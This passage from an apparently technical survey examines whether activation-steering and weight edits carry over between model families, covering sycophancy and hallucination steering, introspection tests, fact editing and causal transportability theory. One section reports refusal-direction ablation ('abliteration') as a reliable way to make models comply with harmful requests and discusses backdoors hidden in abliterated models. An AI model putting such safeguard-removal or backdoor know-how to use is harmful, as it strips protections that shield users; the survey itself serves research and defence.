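### Signed effects in four models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives more direct evidence on signs because it reports signed effects with intervals. It covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and the paper measures the probability that the model gave to that answer.

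Raj computed a separate vector for each model and behaviour, then used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength. The strength also had to keep the loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these choices, unchanged, on new questions.

On the new questions, the 109 distinct edits moved behaviour in the intended direction by 12.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.5 to 14.4). Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The averages by model were 16.8 points for Llama 2, 16.3 for Mistral, 8.8 for Llama 3.1 and 8.1 for Qwen, but the edit strengths differed, so these averages don't compare the models at equal strength. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but between 63% and 70% through Qwen. Applying every edit at 40% of the depth would have missed Qwen's best layers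 and might have made Qwen look unresponsive.

A small effect didn't mean fewer usable edits. An edit counted as usable if it clearly moved the behaviour on new questions and kept benchmark losses within 3 points on new benchmark items. Qwen had 12 usable edits out of 14, and Mistral had 8.

Little of this could reveal a reversal, because Raj looked for the layer where positive and negative steering moved behaviour furthest apart in the intended order, and could choose a strength of zero if nothing helped. If a vector had the opposite of its intended effect at most layers of a model, this procedure would pick one of the other layers or leave the model unedited.

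The transfer tests are more informative because Raj didn't retune the layer or strength for the new topic. In one test, Raj built a vector from sycophancy questions about language-technology research and used it to try to reduce sycophancy on political questions. The table shows the reductions in percentage points, so a negative number means sycophancy increased.

| Model | Reduction on research questions | Reduction on political questions |
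|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.2 (9.0 to 17.4) | 0.8 (−2.7 to 4.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 (21.7 to 31.4) | 7.0 (4.5 to 9.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 (1.3 to 6.6) | −2.6 (−5.5 to −0.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 (1.8 to 5.7) | 8.5 (6.3 to 10.8) |

Each of the four edits worked on the topic it came from. On political questions, sycophancy fell clearly in Llama 3.1 and Qwen but rose in Mistral, where the interval just excludes zero. This meets the definition of a sign reversal, but the Mistral result is one of 16 transfer results for sycophancy. If none of the 16 had a true effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one interval fell entirely on the wrong side of zero. Of the other 15, nine were clearly in the intended direction and six were unclear.

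Raj also tested the hallucination vectors on TruthfulQA. Seven of the eight results were clearly in the intended direction, and the exception was the attempt to reduce hallucination in Qwen.

Another model scored hallucination in free-form answers from 0 to 4. Averaged over the four models, the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the steering was meant to increase or reduce hallucination. An edit that lowers a behaviour on multiple-choice questions can therefore fail to lower it in free-form answers.

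### Reporting an injected concept

Concept injection is another steering experiment that has produced very different results in different models. Researchers steer a model with the vector for a concept such as "bread", then ask whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and at the right layer and strength they sometimes named the concept while still writing coherently.

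*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, describes a search for such a setting in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Above a certain strength, the model reliably named the concept, but its text was nonsense. A finer search around that strength and a search over layers produced no answer that met Lindsey's criteria.

That could mean that Llama can't detect the injection, or only that it doesn't report it. *Latent Introspection* found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported no injection in its answers, even though its intermediate layers carried clear signs of detecting one. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A test with only the plain prompt would have suggested that the edit has no effect on Qwen.

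The false-alarm rate matters because steering may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". In *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, which looks for the best layer and strength in Gemma3-27B, a model passes only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reproduces these experiments on a wide range of models, calls the results "fairly messy", and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Many models deny having mental states at all, so a difference between families may reflect how developers trained them to talk about themselves. Outside researchers can't inject concepts into the strongest candidates for introspection, such as Claude, so the contrast between Claude and the open models remains hard to check.

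### Removing a direction

Removing a model's refusal direction to make it comply with harmful requests is the most dependable edit in these surveys. Siu and colleagues report ratios of 5.96 in Gemma, 7.72 in Llama and 9.40 in Qwen for ACE, and 6.50 in Llama and 4.48 in Qwen for DIM (no figure for Gemma). When the goal was less hallucination, the effects of the same two methods had opposite signs in Gemma and the other models. So the reliability of ablation on refusal doesn't justify trusting it for other behaviours.

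Jisun's *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (August 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether ablation works in one model family and not in another. Jisun looked for two directions in Gemma-2-9b, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One was "recognition", which means showing that one understands what a person is going through, and the other was "resonance", which means responding with warmth. In all three models, activations along each direction separated high-empathy from low-empathy examples.

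Jisun then removed the recognition direction at every layer and token. In Gemma, this lowered a judge model's rating of cognitive empathy on a 7-point scale by 0.40 more than removing random directions did (interval 0.30 to 0.51). In Llama and Qwen, the scores were close to those after removing random directions.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Jisun tested Llama and Qwen on only 15 prompts each. Jisun estimates that those tests could detect only effects of about one point or more. Gemma's effect was less than half that size, so the tests could have missed an equal effect in the other two models.

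Gemma's replies also shrank from about 100 words to 66 after the ablation, and the judge tends to score longer replies higher. After Jisun adjusted for length, the drop in the judge's score was only 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. A separate classifier, which scores empathy from 0 to 2 and reads only the first 64 tokens, still showed a drop of 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35). That makes an effect in Gemma fairly credible, but the classifier's empathy scores didn't separate emotional from neutral conversations in Qwen, so it couldn't have confirmed an effect there.

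Adding the resonance direction reversed the ranking. The classifier's warmth score rose by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma, though Llama's gain appeared at only one of the two layers Jisun tried. Gemma showed the smallest effect here but the clearest when Jisun removed the other direction, so calling a model "easy to steer" makes little sense without naming the direction and the operation.

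All three warmth effects were positive, but Qwen's was about six times Gemma's. Jisun scaled the doses by how much each model's activations vary along the direction, so Gemma's smaller effect could have come from too small a dose. Raising Gemma's dose up to threefold changed the text much more, but the gain never exceeded 0.04.

The final example adds a vector instead of removing a direction, but it was motivated by a concern about ablated models. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and someone could hide a backdoor in one of them, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models,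 but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering edit switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the model.

This failure happened within families, so even the claim that an edit works in Llama can be too broad. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers, so an edit that passes them in every family may still have damaged some of the models.

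### Editing stored facts

The best-known weight edits change a single fact, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A method called ROME, published in 2022, starts by locating a layer whose MLP matters for recalling the fact. It treats the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. The MLP's internal activation on the words "Eiffel Tower" is the key k, and the output Wk is the stored value. ROME then searches for a new value m that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix to

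W' = W + (m − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C measures how keys vary over ordinary text. Multiplying by k gives W'k = Wk + (m − Wk) = m, so the edited layer returns the new value. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts each change so that it leaves a sample of other keys alone.

The search for m runs separately in each model and continues until that model favours the new answer, so an edit would rarely reverse the intended effect by making "Rome" less likely than before on the original question. It can still fail, for instance on a rephrased question.

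Side effects have no such protection. For another fact with key j, the output changes by

W'j − Wj = (m − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹j) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction at the end measures how much the two keys overlap, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose j is the key for the Louvre. If the fraction is 0.3 in one model, the edit shifts the Louvre's value in the same direction as the Eiffel Tower's, and the model may also start to give Rome as the museum's location. If the fraction is −0.3 in another model, the same edit shifts the Louvre's value in the opposite direction. The method doesn't ensure that the overlap is the same in two model families.

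Researchers have known about side effects since the early work on these methods. Da Silva and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found that editing facts can leave a model with contradictory knowledge and unintentionally distort other facts. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that edited facts often don't hold consistently across contexts.

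The effects of weight edits that target behaviour rather than facts have also varied between model families. Abliteration and Astra's edit against looping both had different effects in Gemma than in Qwen.

### What success rates leave out

Most of these surveys count only successes, which doesn't distinguish edits that did nothing from edits that backfired. In 31% of combinations, task vectors gave less than half the accuracy the model reached with five examples. Some of those vectors may have made the model worse than it was without any examples, but Da Silva and colleagues didn't subtract the accuracy without the vector, so their measure can't show this.

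Tuning also hides reversals. If an edit raises a behaviour at some layers and lowers it at others, choosing the best layer for each model will make the models look more alike than they would under fixed settings. Tuned results are useful to someone who can tune the edit before using it, but they are much less useful for predicting what happens when someone copies published settings to a new model family.

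The surveys show that an edit that works in one family often has little or no effect in another. Clear reversals of the intended effect are rare among results with uncertainty intervals. Several of the opposite movements involve outcomes that nobody had tuned the edit for: political lean after steering against hallucination, sycophancy on a new topic, and stated confidence after abliteration. Tuning would produce this pattern, because it fixes the direction of the effect only for the outcome the researcher is tuning for. Anyone reusing an edit in another family therefore has reason to expect a weaker main effect and to check the direction of the side effects.

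## Stating what is claimed to generalize, and to which models

In Fafuła's study, abliteration made both Gemma and Qwen more optimistic but moved their stated confidence in opposite directions. Only the direction of the optimism effect clearly carried over between the models. It is unclear whether its size did too, because the intervals for the two increases overlap. A claim that an edit generalizes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edit, the target models, the outcome, and whether it concerns the direction or the size of the effect.

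### Four ways in which the target can differ from the study

In social science, external validity concerns whether a causal finding holds beyond the study that produced it. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) traces the usual checklist to Cronbach and Shapiro (1982). The checklist covers whether the finding holds for other units, treatments, outcomes and settings, and each of these has a counterpart in a study of edits.

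| Dimension | Counterpart for edits | In Fafuła's study | A target that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Prompts | 1,080 briefings on Warsaw companies | Questions from patients |
| Treatment | Recipe | One publisher's abliteration | Abliteration with another tool |
| Outcome | Behavioural score | Confidence stated as a number | Confident wording, as rated by readers |
| Context | Model family | Gemma and Qwen | Llama |

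Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a Llama model abliterated with another tool will sound overconfident when it answers patients. The last column describes the clinic's case, so Fafuła's result would have to hold despite four changes at once.

The quantity the clinic cares about is the target effect. Let Y(1, c) be the score that a prompt gets when model c has the edit, and Y(0, c) its score when the model doesn't. Then

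studied effect = average over the tested prompts of Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

target effect = average over the target prompts of Y*(1*, c*) − Y*(0*, c*)

The stars mark the target's outcome, recipe and model. A study can be externally valid only for a specified target, because a sufficiently different target will always produce a different result.

The four kinds of difference need different remedies. If only the mix of prompts differs, a researcher can often correct for it afterwards by giving more weight to prompts of the kinds common in the target. There is no comparable correction for a different recipe or score, so the remedy is to use the target's recipe and score in the experiment itself. For example, Raj's hallucination vectors mostly worked on multiple-choice questions but not in free-form answers, and reweighting the multiple-choice questions wouldn't have revealed that.

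Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time to the checklist. Time matters for a claim about "Qwen models" because the phrase includes models that Alibaba hasn't released yet, and nobody can check the claim for those models yet. Naming the checkpoints avoids this problem.

Social scientists have had this vocabulary for decades but rarely use all of it. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals and found that about 65% mentioned external validity, but very few had a section on it.

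### Direction or size

Sign-generalization is the claim that an edit's effect has the same direction in the target models as in the studied models. Effect-generalization is the stronger claim that the effect also has the same size, with or without a stated adjustment.

Whether to claim that an effect's sign or its size generalizes depends on what the claim is for. A theory that the refusal direction also makes a model cautious about money predicts that removing the direction will increase optimism, but not by how much, so checking whether the sign generalizes is enough to test it. Someone deciding whether to use an edit usually needs the size. A formality edit that lowers accuracy by two points may be worth using if it raises formality by 15 points, but not if the gain is only one point.

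Sign-generalization, the claim that an effect keeps its direction, needs weaker assumptions than the claim that it keeps its size, and statisticians have a formal test for it. But small effects can easily change sign. If moving to a new model family can shift an effect by up to five points either way, an effect of +15 stays positive, while an effect of +3 could become negative. Researchers should therefore report the size of the original effect even when they claim only that its direction generalizes.

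### Why more prompts can't stand in for another family

If a study tests an edit only on Qwen, with equal numbers of short and long prompts, researchers can estimate its effect in a setting where 90% of prompts are long by giving the long ones more weight. They can't estimate the effect on Llama this way, because every run came from Qwen and includes whatever Qwen's training contributes to the effect. Testing more prompts would only measure the effect on Qwen more precisely.

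A property raises a question about units if it varies within a study, and about context if it doesn't. Parameter count, for example, is part of the context in a study of one checkpoint, but it varies across a survey of 36 models, so the survey can at least show whether effects change with it.

To predict the effect in an untested family from data on a tested one, a researcher has to assume that family matters only through properties that somebody has measured. The technical name for this assumption is the contextual exclusion restriction, and the measured properties are context moderators. Write Y(t, m, c) for the score that a prompt would get with the edit on (t = 1) or off (t = 0), moderators at the value m, and model family c. The restriction is

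Y(t, m, c) = Y(t, m, c*) for t = 0 and t = 1

Subtracting the case t = 0 from the case t = 1 gives

Y(1, m, c) − Y(0, m, c) = Y(1, m, c*) − Y(0, m, c*)

The claim is that the edit has the same effect on a given prompt in both families whenever the moderators have the same values. The moderators have to be things the edit can't change. For example, a moderator could be how often the unedited model gets stuck in a loop, but not how often the edited model does.

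Half of the restriction, the case t = 0, can be tested without editing the target model. It implies that the two unedited models score the same on a prompt once the moderators match, which anyone can check by running both. A mismatch refutes the restriction as written, but the second equation, which is all the effect requires, could still hold. For example, two models could start from different scores and both gain ten points from the edit.

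The case t = 1 can't be examined until somebody edits the target model. Randomly assigning the edit to prompts within Qwen doesn't help either. It makes the estimate for Qwen trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether Llama differs in some way that nobody measured.

### Marking where two models differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list threats to generalization far more often than they state the conditions that would justify it. Their theory of transportability gives such conditions. In their main example, someone wants to apply the result of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the average effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's age distribution.

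The theory uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to what it affects. The two populations share one diagram, with an extra node S that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. Omitting an arrow from S to a variable means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations.

Astra's edit against looping gives a small diagram with three variables:

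- X is whether the model has the edit.
- L is whether the unedited model gets stuck in a loop on a given maths problem.
- Y is whether the answer is correct.

Arrows run from X to Y and from L to Y. The remaining question is where to draw the arrows from S.

Take first two versions of one model, where the developer trained the newer version not to loop and changed nothing else. S then has a single arrow, to L. With made-up numbers, suppose the old version loops on 90% of problems, and that the edit raises accuracy by 45 points on those and lowers it by 3 points on the rest. The average effect is

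0.90 × 45 − 0.10 × 3 = +40.2 points

If the newer version loops on only 4% of problems, the same two effects with new weights give

0.04 × 45 − 0.96 × 3 = −1.1 points

Transporting the result to the newer version is justified here, and we should expect the effect to reverse sign. Counting the newer version's loops is enough to show this, without editing it. Saying that transport is justified therefore means that we can calculate the effect in the target, which may well have the opposite sign.

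If the target is Gemma 3 270M, S needs an arrow to Y as well. That model solved few of the maths problems without the edit, and it is so small that it would probably fail most of them even if it never looped. Freeing it from a loop would then add much less than 45 points, and holding L fixed doesn't remove that difference. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if holding it fixed blocks every path from S to Y, and no such set exists when S has a direct arrow to Y.

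Their theory has one exception, which helps in medicine but not here. Some New Yorkers take a drug without being in any trial, and if nothing else distinguishes them from those who don't, observing both groups gives the drug's effect directly. A language model doesn't ablate its own directions, so unedited runs of Gemma can't show the edit's effect. The near-zero gain that Novaknown reports comes from editing Gemma, which is the only way to measure it.

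Gemma's gain could be close to zero because it rarely loops, which is Barry's explanation, or because its mathematical ability is weak. The first explanation concerns the arrow to L and the second concerns the arrow to Y. The result doesn't show which arrow was responsible.

A researcher could repair the second case by measuring ability too, for instance by recording which problems the unedited model solves on runs where it doesn't loop. Ability would then vary from problem to problem within Qwen, and the researcher could reweight by it. Using a rough stand-in such as parameter count is riskier, as Pearl and Bareinboim show with a version of the trial that records language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will tend to differ in age, and age determines how they respond. Similarly, two models with the same benchmark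 score may have reached it in different ways and may respond differently to an edit.

An additional assumption could rule out a reversal even without the missing number. If the edit could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, its effect in Gemma couldn't be negative. However, the loss of 3 points in the made-up example already violates this assumption.

The main obstacle to using this theory on model families is deciding which arrows to leave out. If S points at every variable, no mechanism is assumed to be the same in both populations, and nothing transfers. Llama and Qwen come from different companies with different training data, and little is known about which of their mechanisms match. For now, a diagram is most useful for showing what a claim of generalization assumes.

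### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues apply these ideas to interpretability. They ask whether a steering vector that makes GPT-4 honest on one set of prompts would work on other prompts or in other models, and note that the field has mostly not adopted the tools for answering such questions.

Different claims about refusal need different kinds of evidence. If a classifier can predict refusal from a model's activations, this supports the claim that the activations carry information about refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, this supports the stronger claim that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, that the edit will work on new kinds of jailbreak, or that the model represents refusal along the edited direction. The last claim would need further evidence,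 such as transfer to other kinds of text.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims (95% interval roughly 44 to 63%), readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. Typically, researchers intervened on a component and then wrote that it "encodes" something or that it was "the circuit" for a task. The figure falls to 47% if some of these phrases are read as convention. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, and ratings of claim strength from seven language models given the same instructions agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

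Their score also doesn't detect the kind of overstatement that matters most for model families, because it only compares the type of claim with the type of method. Suppose researchers steer one Llama checkpoint and conclude that "adding this vector reduces refusal in language models." The claim and the evidence both concern an intervention, so the score would show no gap, even though the claim covers models they didn't test. Authors need to check the type of claim and the models it covers separately.

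An edit only has to work where somebody uses it, so a company that edits, tests and deploys one checkpoint can largely ignore the edit's effect in other families. Findley and colleagues similarly argue that a study of Malawi that applies to only two other countries is perfectly acceptable, provided its authors say so.

But "where somebody uses it" is also a target, and it usually differs from the test. Users write prompts that the test didn't include, and the company may later change the token limit or replace the checkpoint. Joshi and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection, citing edits to stored facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question. The objection is strongest when testing takes little effort and failures are easy to see. It is much weaker when an edit is meant to prevent something rare and harmful, because the company can't wait for the edit to fail in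 use.

### What two models can have in common

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say that two models contain the same thing for an edit to act on. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a component of one model may correspond to a component of another:

- Functional: both do the same job.
- Positional: both sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
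- Developmental: both appear at the same point in training.
- Relational: both interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: both occupy a matching region of weight space or activation space.

Trott regards the functional kind as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the others as additional evidence.

Trott tested which kinds hold in an easy case, that of attention heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family built for research, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions that differed only in random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. Trott gave every version the same stories at 16 stages of training and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

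Such heads formed at very similar times across versions. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and it emerged slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. The heads' location varied much more across versions. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

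This matters for any recipe that specifies a layer. An edit aimed at these heads in layer 3 of the smallest model would reach them in some versions and miss them in others, even though the versions share an architecture and training data. If position can vary this much with the seed, there is little reason to assume it stays the same between Llama and Qwen. A recipe that searches for the best layer in each model needs only a functional match to locate its target. For the edit to have the same effect, later layers must also use that target in the same way, which is a relational match.

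The result is limited to one model family, and Trott measured where heads direct their attention without testing whether the models' predictions depend on those heads. Steering directions may also be more consistent in position than single heads are.

### Whether there is a population of models

Trott also points out that the available language models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. This makes it hard to generalize from a set of tested models to language models at large. It isn't even clear what a representative sample would look like.

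Researchers choose model families because they are popular, open and small enough to run, so their results don't support a statistical estimate of how widely an edit works. If nine families were instead drawn at random from a large population and the edit worked in all nine, one could say with 95% confidence that it works in at least 72% of that population (since 0.72 to the ninth power is about 0.05). Without random selection, the 72% doesn't describe any population that a reader would care about.

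The objection doesn't rule out every claim that an edit generalizes. Findley and colleagues separate generalizability, where the studied cases belong to the target population, from transportability, where they don't. Only the first depends on how well the studied cases represent a population. A company that hosts four models can test an edit on all four, so it doesn't need to infer the effect on any of them. To predict the effect on a fifth model before editing it, the company needs to know how that model differs from the four and whether the effect depends on those differences. This is easier to work out if the four tests were harmonized, meaning they made the same comparison and measured the outcome in the same way.

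## Making an edit comparable between models

Suppose one team finds that a formality edit raises formality by 12 points in a Qwen model, and another team finds that it lowers formality by 4 points in a Llama model. The models may respond differently, or the teams may have run different experiments. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, split the gap between two such results into three parts:

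gap = target discrepancy + artifactual discrepancy + noise

The target discrepancy is how much the effect changes when the same study design moves to a new setting, here from Qwen to Llama. The artifactual discrepancy is how much the effect changes when the design changes and the setting stays the same. Their example is a drug trial, where doubling the dose would change the effect even in the same patients. (The published formula subtracts the artifactual term, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition of it.)

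To separate the target discrepancy from the artifactual one, the second team could rerun its Llama test with the first team's recipe and scoring. If the result is +7, the target discrepancy is 12 − 7 = 5 points and the artifactual discrepancy is 7 − (−4) = 11 points, ignoring noise. In that case, the edit raises formality in both models, and the reversal came from the teams' different recipes and scoring.

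Rerunning the Llama test this way harmonizes the two studies, meaning that their details play the same role in each setting, even if they aren't identical. Slough and Tyson prove that comparing signs is informative about sign-generalization only when the studies are harmonized. Without harmonization, an edit's effect can appear to reverse when it is the same across models, or appear consistent when it really does reverse.

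Adding more studies averages out random noise but doesn't solve this, because every unharmonized study adds another design that could flip the sign. Slough and Tyson prove that adding studies can enlarge but never shrink the set of cases in which designs alone produce conflicting signs. Mixed signs across twenty steering papers that each use a different method are therefore weak evidence that model families differ. Agreement across twenty different designs would be harder to dismiss, unless they shared a flaw, as the early DoLa evaluations did.

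Full harmonization may be impossible in practice, and Slough and Tyson leave open how much harm a small mismatch does. For edits, the harm depends on which choice is mismatched.

### Extraction

Every model should get the same contrast data, which can mean the same texts or the same instructions for producing texts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) took the second approach and had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B each write honest and dishonest answers to the same 50 scenarios. The texts differ between the models but play the same role, so the data still count as harmonized.

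The extraction method should match too, because it can matter more in one family than in another. Herbster and colleagues compared honesty directions found by logistic regression with those found by difference of means. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen.

A direction can also be mostly noise. *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, describes extracting a formality direction from 69 pairs of texts in each of three models. Steering Mistral-7B with its direction barely changed formality at any strength. Repeating the extraction on different subsets of the pairs suggested that the problem was a noisy direction rather than a resistant model. With 90% of the pairs, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral, with 70% of the pairs, three comparisons gave similarities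 of −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69.

A negative similarity means that two extractions point in roughly opposite directions. Whether the edit makes Mistral's text more formal or more casual could then depend on which pairs were sampled, and an unlucky sample would look like a reversal. The test was somewhat harder on Mistral, because bamdad gives no figure for it with 90% of the pairs, and Qwen's similarity also dropped to 0.64 with 70%. But Mistral's sentiment direction reached 0.95 with the same share of the data, so the problem was specific to formality.

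A simpler error is possible because the tool used here relies on principal component analysis, which finds an axis but not which end of it is formal. The software assigns the ends afterwards, and if it got them wrong in one model, that model's whole dose-response curve would be reversed. Checking that formal texts have a higher average component along the direction than casual ones rules this out. Orientation alone doesn't explain Mistral's problem, since flipped copies of one stable axis would have similarities close to −1 or +1.

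### Layer

When two models have different numbers of layers, their layers have no natural pairing. Researchers can edit the same layer number in both, the layer at the same fraction of the depth, or the layer that works best in each model.

Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to tell their two models to hide a failure or be dismissive, then steered them towards honesty or compassion at each layer. Steering worked best at about 29–40% of the depth in Llama-3.3-70B and at about 50% in Qwen3.6-27B. At the best layers, adding a fixed multiple of the honesty vector raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100 in Llama and from 31 to 80 in Qwen. The table shows where each matching rule would put the honesty edit in Llama, given Qwen's best layer.

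| Matching rule | Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers) | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | 32 | 32 |
| Same fraction of depth | 32 | 40 |
| Best layer in each model | 32 | 26 |

Matching by fraction puts the edit furthest from Llama's best layer. It would also be risky for compassion, because strong fixed steering beyond layer 30 severely damaged the coherence of Llama's text. A low compassion score at layer 40 might only mean that the text was incoherent.

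Using the same layer and strength for every model can mislead even within a family. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as "Paris". With the strength fixed and the layer set at two-thirds of the depth, the share of concepts that passed their tests jumped between 25% and 88% from one model size to the next. When they chose each model's layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%, and every model's best layer was at about 80% of the depth. The second analysis also used a wider set of concepts, so the layer may not account for all of the improvement.

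Plotting the edit's effect at every layer is the best way to spot this kind of false reversal. If the two models' curves have the same shape but one is shifted to earlier or later layers, a comparison at a single layer can show opposite signs even though the edit works similarly in both.

### Dose

Suppose a researcher adds a unit vector, multiplied by a coefficient α of 8, to an activation in each of two models. If the activation has a norm of 20 in the first model, the edit is 8/20 = 40% of the activation's norm. If the norm is 400 in the second, the edit is only 2%.

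The fraction matters more than the absolute size because, as *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) explains, later layers normalize the residual stream before they use it. This discards its length and keeps its direction. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is that fraction. The edit in the example therefore turns the activation by about 22 degrees in one model and about 1 degree in the other.

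*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the norms of steering vectors vary by three orders of magnitude between Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 models of similar width. The largest norms were about 1,150 in Qwen and 24 in Llama, so multiplying both vectors by the same coefficient would make the edit to Qwen almost 50 times as large as the edit to Llama.

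The usual remedy is to set the dose as a fraction c of the activation's own norm:

h' = h + c‖h‖v

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula for three models, with values of c from 0 to 1. The formula works only for methods that add a vector. Other methods, such as those that rotate the activation, have no directly comparable setting.

Normalizing can introduce its own error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the direction from the last real token of each prompt, but the average norm it used for scaling included padding, the filler tokens that make all prompts in a batch the same length. The dose could therefore depend on the lengths of the prompts in the batch.

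Wu and colleagues argue that raw coefficients made larger Qwen3 models look steadily easier to steer, although the true dose varied between 12% and 27% of the activation norm with no clear pattern. They attribute the trend to a combination of raw units, the scoring method and a fixed layer and strength, and report that correcting any one of these removes it. The evidence for this explanation is thin. With the scoring held fixed, the estimated slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size with raw units and fixed settings, and +0.31 with both corrected. Both intervals include zero, so five models are too few to show whether a trend exists. Even without a trend, the varying dose is enough reason not to compare models in raw units.

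The same relative dose can still affect two models differently. In bamdad's tests, Qwen's formality effect peaked at a relative dose of about 0.055, then reversed as the text degenerated. Llama's effect kept growing up to 0.197, the highest dose at which its text stayed coherent. Between those doses, a stronger edit tends to make Qwen's text less formal and Llama's more formal. A researcher who tested only two doses in this range might report that more steering has opposite effects in the two models, so it helps to show each model's whole curve, starting from zero.

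Some researchers match doses by the edit's effect instead of its size. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts the strength until each method reaches the same average concept score. This works for comparing side effects, but if the concept score is close to the outcome of interest, it would hide the difference the researcher wants to measure.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, avoid this by measuring the disturbance on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. They adjust the strength of every direction until the average divergence κ is between 0.09 and 0.11. For small edits,

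κ ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where c is now the absolute strength and the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the activation. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, it needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance. Matching norms ignores this difference. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts, and it doesn't guarantee an equal push on the target behaviour.

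### Prompt rendering

The token-by-token comparison that exposed Fafuła's garbled Gemma template works for any edited model and its base, but not for models from different families, because each family splits text into tokens differently. The researcher can still compare the full text each model receives and check which token the edit acts on. For example, "the last token of the prompt" may be the end of the question in one model and a marker that opens the reply in another.

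Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, gave four chat models the same plain text without any chat template, so templates couldn't cause differences between the models. They also checked that adding an answer didn't change how the prompt split into tokens. However, people rarely use chat models without a template. Using each model's official template is more realistic but makes the inputs less alike. Running one model both ways shows how much the template affects the results.

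### Outcome

Gao and colleagues held a steering direction fixed and changed only how the model had to answer. The models read about a behaviour in a social setting and classified it as taboo, normal or expected by choosing a letter. The researchers built the directions with the key A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected. A direction from "taboo" to "expected" might therefore push the model towards the meaning "expected" or towards the letter C.

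To tell these apart, they changed the key. If A now means "expected" and C means "normal", a direction that carries the meaning should favour A, while one that carries the letter should still favour C. The score is the difference in log-likelihood between two answers. Averaged over the four models, the directions shifted it towards the intended answer by 4.63 under the original key. Under the five other keys, the shift towards the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, but the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to +2.18. It was negative for two of the five keys, so relabelling the options alone reversed the measured effect in those cases.

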